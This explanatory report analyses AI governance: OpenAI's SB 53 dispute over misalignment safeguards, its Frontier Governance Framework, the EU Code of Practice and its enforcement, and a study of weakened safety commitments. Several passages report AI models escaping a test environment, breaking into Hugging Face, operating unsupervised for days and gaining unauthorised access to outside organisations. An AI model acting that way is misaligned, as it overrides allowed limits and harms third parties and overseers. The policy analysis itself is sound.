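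The appendix suggests proving this with evaluations of long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted it had no robust evaluations of this kind and relied on proxy tests. It told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The evidence on the model's autonomy was mixed. The American government testers saw it make progress over tens of hours of analysis, but Irregular, a security company, found it solved none of the multi-stage attacks in one of its test suites. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

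OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two capabilities. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If it had applied the cautious standard to both, the safeguards would probably have been required even on its own reading.

The text supports the Midas Project's position. OpenAI would also have struggled to argue that it had met the requirement. It monitored internal use of its coding models only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. Its best remaining argument would have been that its internal use was not "large-scale", a term the framework does not define.

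### What the Attorney General did

The office of California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office seems to have taken no public enforcement action over the release. It may have looked into the complaint and found no violation, or it may never have opened a case.

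OpenAI could have avoided the dispute with little effort by adding the autonomy condition to its framework, with a published justification, before it released the model. It published an explanatory note instead. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity rather than admitting that it had not followed its plan. Nolan reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little of developers.

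Under SB 53, the note needs a justification if it materially changed the promise, but not if it only explained it. If developers can narrow a promise by saying what they had meant all along, the duty to justify changes will accomplish little.

### Why vague promises are safer for the company

SB 53 gives developers a reason to choose wording that is hard to breach, and the February dispute shows the risk of being precise. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate safeguards" against misalignment, it could have replied that none were appropriate for this model, and the Attorney General would have had to prove in court that this technical judgement was wrong. The fine would be small for a company of OpenAI's size, but an official finding that it had broken a safety promise might still harm it.

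This incentive could also affect ratings and disclosures. Much of the evidence against OpenAI came from its own system card, where it reported its precautionary High rating, the lack of robust autonomy tests and the limits of its monitoring. If caution and candour expose a company to legal claims, its staff may wait for firmer evidence before raising a rating and write less about weaknesses. SB 53 limits this by forbidding misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can say less without misleading anyone.

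On the other hand, outsiders gain a text that someone can enforce. The Midas Project cannot itself sue for the penalty, but it could compare two public documents and present the difference as a possible breach of the law. OpenAI had to defend its reading in public within days. Precise promises also help employees who might report a violation, because they make violations easier to recognise.

Precise wording can also help the company, because a developer that has met a clear test can prove it complied. Developers therefore have the most reason to be vague about promises they are unsure they can keep, which are often the promises that matter most for safety.

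### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May, sixteen weeks after it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The company said that the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. OpenAI designates the new document as its framework under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that the European Code of Practice requires.

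| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Severity of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
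| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 for most risks |
| At the top level | Halt further development until safeguards are specified | No specific rule; no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Misaligned models | Specific safeguards for High cyber capability | "Appropriate" mitigations for loss of control |
| Outside experts | Under conditions that OpenAI judges | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
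| Changes | Review at least yearly | Yearly assessment; changelog with justifications within 30 days |
| Frontier safety laws named | None | SB 53, the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |

Much of the new vocabulary comes from the authorities. OpenAI uses the European terms "systemic risk" and "harmful manipulation", and it defines loss of control partly by SB 53's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft. But like Anthropic, it took the thresholds in its legal document from its own policy. The top cybersecurity tier repeats that policy's definition of Critical almost word for word, and the tier below closely follows its definition of High.

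The laws widened what OpenAI covers, at least on paper. Its threshold for financial damage is more than a hundred times lower in the new document. Persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework thirteen months earlier, returned as harmful manipulation. But OpenAI set no tiers for it, called its approach exploratory, and argued that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. Nuclear and radiological weapons also returned by name, but the two higher tiers for weapons describe only biological and chemical threats. For manipulation and for nuclear and radiological weapons, OpenAI has adopted the authorities' categories but has not yet written thresholds that could restrict a model.

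The new document sets weaker consequences for reaching a risk threshold than the Preparedness Framework does. The Framework pairs each threshold with safeguards, whereas most tiers in the new document come with examples of what a model at that level can do. The new document also omits the requirement at the centre of the February dispute and the promise to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI does commit not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it decides what is acceptable.

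If OpenAI released a similar model today, the Midas Project would have a weaker legal complaint. The clause about misalignment is still in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has designated a different document as its framework under SB 53. A lawyer could point out that OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, and that the new one refers readers to an appendix of the old one for governance details. The ban on misleading statements also applies. These arguments are less direct than showing that OpenAI broke its designated framework.

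There is no evidence that the February dispute caused any of this. Anthropic had split its own documents before the dispute. OpenAI also needed to satisfy the European Code, and a company writing one text for two authorities might well choose general language. But the incentive to be vague would lead to the same result. OpenAI also assigned its legal department to oversee updates and determine which ones are required, whereas under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes.

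The old policy came into dispute again after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Several safety experts argued that the models had reached the Critical level, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but noted that the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels" and that nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the models had shown this. The models had reportedly operated independently for days, so they also seemed to have the autonomy that OpenAI had said in February was missing. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the Critical threshold and promised a technical report. By then, Nolan was describing the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment rather than a legal requirement.

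Vague wording gives a developer no protection from older laws. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen attorneys general from other states wrote to Altman that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, among other laws. They told the company to preserve its records and asked it to stop testing advanced hacking until it could show that it could test safely. California's attorney general was not among them, and they did not mention SB 53 or either framework.

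### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI's global affairs team called on California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

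*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, although the legislature's analysis lists the company as neither a supporter nor an opponent. Engadget dates the opposition to 2024, but the bill before the legislature that year was SB 1047. In a 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI argued against placing large companies' burdens on small ones: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

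One explanation for the change is that OpenAI learned from the July incident. The proposal closely fits what happened and addresses a gap in SB 53, whose reporting rules don't cover most break-ins that hurt nobody. OpenAI also changed its own conduct. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls, and that it said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

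But OpenAI had begun to accept state safety laws before the incident. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposed a national framework that would build on the emerging consensus in those laws. The Institute for Security and Technology summarises this part of the plan as "reverse federalism", with SB 53 among the state laws to be codified. The incident can explain why OpenAI asked for monitoring in August, but not why it had already stopped treating the state laws as a problem. By June it had to comply with SB 53 anyway, and a single national rule would be easier to follow than a different one in each state.

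OpenAI probably also acted out of concern for its reputation. It made the request a month after it disclosed the break-in and 18 days after the letter from the fifteen attorneys general. By supporting a stricter law in the post, OpenAI could reassure officials and investors without committing itself to anything.

The remaining explanation is advantage over rivals. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added costs could become a "moat" that protects established companies from newer ones, although he thought the safeguards might be needed too. His company specialises in AI control systems, so it might gain from stricter rules. The worry about start-ups applies only if California extends the new duties to smaller companies, because SB 53's framework requirements cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. An advantage over other large developers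 is more plausible. OpenAI has already paid for stronger controls and accepted the delays, and a law would make its biggest competitors do the same. But a company that sincerely wanted to be careful would also want the law to bind its competitors.

Of these explanations, learning best accounts for what OpenAI asked for. Reputation and rivalry help explain why it asked publicly, and why it asked for a law instead of only improving its own controls. In the proposals that Engadget and Quiroz-Gutierrez describe, OpenAI did not ask for the independent audits or higher penalties that the legislature had removed from SB 53. If the legislature adopts a monitoring duty, the statute will set the wording, and OpenAI will not be able to amend it or settle its meaning with a note in a system card.

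## The European Code of Practice and its signatories

Anthropic and OpenAI took the terms "systemic risk" and "harmful manipulation" in their compliance documents from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the law behind it binds companies either way. On paper the Code is stricter than SB 53, because signatories promise to develop, release or use a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable.

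### Who wrote the Code

The law behind the Code is the EU's AI Act. Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires the developers of the most advanced models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Article 55 gives almost no detail on how to carry out these duties, so the Code supplies that detail.

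The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind the safety and security chapter, with six vice-chairs. Nearly 1,000 participants commented on successive drafts, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) gave working group members and observers until 30 March 2025 to respond. The final text appeared on 10 July.

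Developers, civil society groups and independent experts were among those who commented on the Code. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told companies the Code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". She was trying to persuade companies to sign, and her words don't show who won the arguments over the text, so they are weak evidence of regulatory capture.

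The chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, but did not list them. They assumed the chapter would apply to only about five to 15 companies. They warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to limit the duties to the most capable ones.

### What a signature is worth

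Under Article 55 of the AI Act, companies may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard exists, meaning a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. Only the harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity. The Code itself (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog, wrongly says that following the Code creates a "presumption of compliance" with the Act.

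A company that follows the Code still has to show that it complies with the law, but it can do so by a method the authorities have approved. If following the Code created a presumption of compliance, the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the law. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

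Signing also brings practical benefits. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and to trust them more. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way, for instance with a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with the Code's, so they may still have to explain themselves in the Code's terms. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

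The Commission has limited control over signatories. A company can withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, will review the Code at least every two years, but it has to invite signatories to sign each new version. Breaching the Code is not itself an offence, so to penalise a signatory the Commission would have to show that the company had breached the AI Act. By contrast, California can penalise a large developer under SB 53 for breaching the developer's own framework.

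### The safety chapter as a procedure

Every company that follows the safety and security chapter must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers.

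The chapter has ten commitments, which together make up a procedure:

1. The company writes a safety framework and completes it at least two weeks before releasing a model. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.
2. It identifies the systemic risks of the model. These include the four above and any others it finds, such as risks to public health or democratic processes, and it writes scenarios for how each could happen.
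3. It sets acceptable levels in advance. For each of the four risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also estimates when its models will reach the next tier.
4. It evaluates the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody qualified.
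5. It compares the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin. If a risk is not acceptable, the company withholds, restricts or recalls the model as necessary, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the office agrees and receives an interim report. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail.
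7. It updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, and reviews its framework at least once a year. Every new version needs a changelog that explains how and why the text changed.

The safety margin could account for tests that understate a model's ability. Suppose a lab decides that a model reaches a cyber tier if it solves 60 per cent of a set of simulated attacks, and its newest model solves 52 per cent. If similar tests have understated earlier models' ability by up to ten percentage points, the true figure could be 62 per cent, so the lab should apply the tier's safeguards.

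The Code does not say where any tier should begin, so a company that wants fewer obligations can set its tiers high, as it can under SB 53. But it must then justify them to an authority that sees the unredacted document. The public sees much less, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The European system relies mainly on review by an authority, while California relies on publication and gives no agency the power to reject a framework.

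Most of the reporting deadlines are also shorter than California's general limit of 15 days, although California allows only 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, compares the two systems. Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day rule covers cyberattacks that injure nobody, most of which a developer need not report under SB 53. Near misses can also require a signatory to reassess its framework or update its report.

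### What the companies had already written

Much of this procedure came from the developers. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft with published documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's safety and security measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. A relevant passage does not necessarily commit a company to the same measure, and the researchers say their comparison does not indicate legal compliance. The comparison also predates the final version, which reduced the draft's 16 safety commitments to ten.

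*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) helps show which parts were new by comparing the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including the one for medical devices. The companies were ahead of the standards in setting capability thresholds and using outside testing. But they often did not state how they defined risk, why they had chosen a threshold, or how a test result related to the likelihood and severity of harm.

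| Element | Company frameworks in 2025 | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Common, often without a stated rationale | Must be measurable, and the company must justify them |
| Likelihood and severity of harm | Often unstated | An estimate of both for each risk |
| Responsibility | A named officer or committee | Enough staff, money and computing power to do the job |
| Outside testing | Varied in extent and in what triggered it | Required, with two exceptions |
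| Incident reports | In some frameworks | Deadlines of two to 15 days |
| Revision | Common | Changelog, and a copy for the AI Office |

The Code therefore seems to combine the companies' thresholds with the practices of older safety industries. However, the comparison with standards is not fully independent of the Code, because Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups. She may have looked for gaps that the Code had already tried to fill. Overlapping roles like hers are typical of normative isomorphism. Michael Chen, for example, co-wrote both the Oxford mapping and METR's guide for company staff.

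### What the signatories took from the Code

Google DeepMind made the clearest change to a voluntary policy. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions with them, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

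Google had signed the Code, and the timing of its new threshold is consistent with European influence. The threshold appeared about ten weeks after the Code's final text and seven weeks after the legal duties began. The wording fits even better, because "harmful manipulation" is the Code's name for the risk, and Google's definition and the Code's both combine beliefs and behaviour, high stakes and repeated interaction. OpenAI, by contrast, had called its version of the category "persuasion".

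Google DeepMind gave a different reason, saying in its announcement that the threshold built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people, on which it had published in 2024. This is credible, since a company cannot easily write a threshold for a danger it has never studied. But the research had existed for more than a year without leading to a threshold, so the Code probably explains the threshold's timing and name. Competition is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI had removed persuasion from its main policy in April 2025. The new threshold widened the scope of Google's promises, but the same revision loosened its conditions for release.

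Google also kept its own term, "Critical Capability Level", whereas Anthropic and OpenAI adopted numbered tiers of systemic risk, though only in their compliance documents. Both added manipulation as a risk later than Google did, Anthropic in March 2026 and OpenAI in May. The Commission's power to issue fines began that August, so both may have been responding more to approaching enforcement than to the Code's publication. The Code almost certainly prompted OpenAI's change, because OpenAI presents its document as the public summary that the Code requires.

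OpenAI adopted the Code's manipulation category, but its published document has no tiers for that risk. Under the Code, a company may replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the list of four, which includes manipulation. The unredacted framework at the AI Office may contain the tiers. If it doesn't, OpenAI is not following the Code on this point, but only the company and the AI Office can know.

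Changelogs are stronger evidence of borrowing than they first appear. Zhu noticed that Anthropic's compliance document promises one, although SB 53 does not require it. The Code does require one. OpenAI's document also promises a changelog and adopts California's 30-day deadline for justifying changes. Two companies are unlikely to have arrived at this combination without consulting both texts. But Anthropic had already published a changelog for its voluntary policy in 2024, so the Code may simply have required competitors to do what Anthropic was already doing.

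The case is weaker for Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The maximum interval matches the six months that the Code allows between updates, and the contents are similar. But Anthropic uses a different name for the reports, and it chose six months as the interval between its full evaluations in October 2024, long before the Code was final, so the match doesn't establish who influenced whom.

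### xAI and Meta

The Commission lists twenty-one companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the others are smaller firms, such as Pleias and Aleph Alpha, and the chairs did not expect many companies to fall under the safety chapter. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of the Code's reach among frontier developers.

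xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. It complained publicly that the rest of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

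The law firm Paul Weiss quotes a statement that the Code guides companies on their existing duties "without creating new ones". This is a formal answer to Kaplan's objection, since a company may comply by other means, but the objection has some force in practice. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity, while the Code lists measures such as 256-bit encryption and periodic tests of employees' integrity. A company that refuses to sign may have to explain how its own measures compare.

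Neither xAI nor Meta had a counterpart to Google's manipulation threshold when Google introduced it. Meta's framework, from February 2025, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. xAI published a revised framework in August 2025, three weeks after signing the safety chapter, and still organised it under two headings, malicious use and loss of control. Signing did not immediately bring xAI's public policy into line with the Code. xAI may have had too little time, and the AI Office had said that it would treat signatories who needed longer as acting in good faith.

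Later changes at either company are harder to attribute to the Code. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, whether or not a company has signed the Code, and it covers every risk the Code lists except manipulation. Manipulation is therefore the best marker of the Code's influence. If Meta adopted a threshold for it under that name, the Code would be a likely source, even though Meta never signed.

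### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times SB 53's limit for a single violation. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn. The rules will not be enforceable for another year against models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025.

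The first requests for information went out that same month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

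According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation, and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead reports that the replies from over 30 companies concerned safety and security. It adds that Chinese firms were among the recipients and that a request does not establish a violation. Mondaq's distinction is more specific and seems more reliable.

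The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report of 14 October, says the office had first judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The judges in Edelman's study, by contrast, often deferred to employers' procedures.

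Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. One likely reason is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's agent escaped from a test environment, so the company could argue that the Act did not yet cover the model. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

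The signatories may have agreed to report more than the Act's disputed text requires. The Code commits them to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the chapter expressly includes development before release. If the experts who doubt that the Act reaches this far are right, a signatory that did not report a break-in during testing would breach the Code but might not break the law. The Commission might then be unable to fine it, and the Code's broader coverage would depend on the company's willingness to comply.

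By mid-October the Commission seems not to have announced any breaches or fines under these rules, but it was preparing to rely less on what companies report. It was building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself. A Commission spokesman also said it was high time for developers to get those models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which summarises a report by the German outlet Heise.

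### A floor for some, a ceiling for others?

The Code is a clear improvement on paper for companies that had promised little. Several of the frameworks METR surveyed did not set capability thresholds or commit to testing that draws out a model's full ability. A signatory with an advanced model has to do both. It must also give an official the evidence, including at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, so copying a competitor's framework would not be enough. The weakness is that companies that reject this scrutiny can decline to sign, although they still have to comply with the Act.

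The strongest companies may do only what the Code requires. The drafters tried to prevent this by repeatedly asking for methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which they define as going beyond best practice. If one developer invents a better test, the AI Office can in principle expect the same from the others. But a company that adheres to the Code has already secured most of the legal benefit and would gain little from the Commission by doing more. Developing a better test could even raise the standard it has to meet.

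The Code's security rules show both effects. Signatories must protect their models against outside attackers comparable to ten skilled professionals with several months and €1 million to spend. For the most dangerous models, Anthropic's recommendation to the industry would probably require protection against states, which is a much higher standard. Yet the Code also requires protection against insiders, including senior staff and the models themselves. This goes further than Anthropic, one of the most careful developers, which had excluded sophisticated insiders from its voluntary standard in May 2025, two months before the final Code.

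The same is true of holding models back. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but as a signatory it remains committed to developing a model only if the risks are acceptable. This promise is looser than the old one because Anthropic can write its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the Code bases those criteria on capabilities, propensities, risk estimates and similar measures, and does not mention competitors' behavior. A company that called a risk acceptable because its rivals posed the same one would have to defend that argument to the AI Office.

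There is little evidence so far that the Code acted as a ceiling. OpenAI loosened its main policy before the final text existed, and Anthropic and Google loosened theirs on grounds related to competitors, which the Code does not encourage. The Code has mainly added subjects and paperwork. Whether it also holds companies to safeguards depends on whether the AI Office can judge their reasoning. In July 2025 the chairs thought the Office could not yet do this well enough. They called for 100 people in its safety unit, faster hiring and higher pay, and warned that the best candidates would otherwise go to places like Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce.

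## What twelve developers changed when they revised their frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all loosened promises in their voluntary policies, but the changes at three prominent companies don't show whether frameworks in general grew weaker. In a September 2026 study, Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks of all twelve developers that had published one and compared successive versions, commitment by commitment. About three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them. The study offers much less evidence on whether the law caused this, although some individual changes are revealing.

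Five of the twelve (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) had never issued a second numbered or dated version. The results therefore describe seven companies, which had made 19 revisions between them. Zhu traced 12 of these in full for the main results. For most of the others, Anthropic had published a copy with every change marked.

### How Zhu counted the changes

The unit of the study is a commitment, meaning any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". A plain description of current practice, such as "we test every model", counts as a firm commitment. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and gave it one of five codes:

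- retained, if nothing material changed;
- strengthened, if for example it now covers more models or has a lower threshold;
- weakened, if it moved the other way, or in both directions at once;
- removed;
- relocated, if it survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations.

A commitment in the newer version counts as added if it has no counterpart in the older one. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who is responsible, how firm it is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Renumbering a commitment or rewording it at the same strength doesn't count.

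Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, usually a changelog or an announcement. Zhu counts a change as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the kind of commitment, but not the direction of the change, and silent otherwise. Zhu uses "silent" to describe the public record and does not claim that anyone meant to hide anything.

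The silent revision rate comes in a strict and a lenient form. If M is the number of material changes, S the number that are silent and P the number that are partially announced, then:

- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

Microsoft's revision of February 2026 contained 21 material changes. In its changelog, the company announced three of them, partially announced five and left out 13. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is 18 out of 21, or 86 per cent. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out entirely, is 13 out of 21, or 62 per cent. These estimates are rough because there were so few changes, and the 95 per cent interval for the strict rate is 65 to 95 per cent.

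### What the revisions did

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| xAI, 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account |
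| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent, with an interval of 70 to 80 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The result doesn't depend on any one company, since leaving out each in turn gives shares between 67 and 78 per cent. The frameworks also grew longer, with 173 new commitments that the 75 per cent excludes. If these are included, the share falls to slightly less than half. Whether a framework as a whole got weaker depends on what the new commitments are worth, which a count can't measure.

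Companies gave accounts of their changes for eight of the revisions. These accounts did not identify 64 per cent of the material changes on the strict reading (59 to 69 per cent) and 30 per cent on the lenient reading (26 to 35 per cent). The two readings differ on about a third of the changes, for which the company mentioned the general kind of commitment but did not say what had happened to it.

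Companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Zhu reads this as a sign of decoupling, because a company that cares about its formal display would advertise what it adds and stay quiet about what it loosens. But the evidence is fairly thin. On the lenient reading the gap almost disappears (33 per cent against 30), so companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about the weakenings. The significance test also treats every change as independent, although one team usually writes a whole changelog. The gap was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, which would happen by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time, but some of those comparisons rest on only two or four strengthenings.

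### Before and after SB 53

Zhu also split the revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The intervals below come from applying Zhu's method to the study's counts.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened them | 78% (71 to 84) | 72% (65 to 79) |
| Strict silent rate | 60% (52 to 68) | 67% (61 to 73) |

Weakening became slightly less common and silence slightly more common, but the intervals overlap in both rows. Even a larger difference would be weak evidence about the law's effect, because the two groups contain different companies. OpenAI appears only before the date, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only after it. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a silent rate for both periods. Anthropic's rose from 56 to 67 per cent, and Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 per cent.

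The date is also a poor dividing line because companies knew the final text of SB 53 from September 2025, and the European duties had begun that August. xAI issued a new version on 30 December 2025, two days before the law applied, and the study counts it as "before". SB 53's rules on changes may not have covered some of the later revisions. Anthropic had designated a separate document as its statutory framework, and the law may not apply to Naver, a South Korean company.

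There was little reason to expect developers to disclose more of their changes anyway. A company can satisfy both SB 53's duty to justify changes and the European Code's changelog duty with a general sentence that doesn't list the commitments it altered. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction.

### Microsoft takes its review interval from the law

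Microsoft's revision is the clearest case in the collection of a developer adopting its regulators' norms. In the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from February 2025, Microsoft promised to discuss every six months how the policy might need to improve. In the 2026 version, it promises to do so at least every twelve months. The changelog presents the whole revision as an update following the European Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and lists "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" among the changes.

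Microsoft could have kept its six-month review interval and still complied with SB 53 and the Code, which both require a review at least once a year. It moved to the legal minimum instead, and the timing, the exact number and the company's stated reason all suggest that the law prompted the change. Even so, Zhu counts the change as only partially announced, because readers can't tell from the word "adjusting" that the interval doubled.

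The change probably reduced safety only slightly. The average time between a problem arising and the next discussion rose from three months to six. But Microsoft published no new version between February 2025 and February 2026, so any mid-year discussion it held had no public result.

Microsoft also now uses legal definitions to determine which models it tests. Under the 2025 version, it screened any model that it expected to have frontier capabilities or whose initial training took more than 10^26 operations. It now screens any model that falls under the frontier rules of laws such as the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. This widens the promise in one respect, because the European threshold is ten times lower. But an unusually efficient model that stays below the legal thresholds may now go unscreened, even if Microsoft expects it to be very capable. The promise will also narrow automatically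 if legislators narrow their laws.

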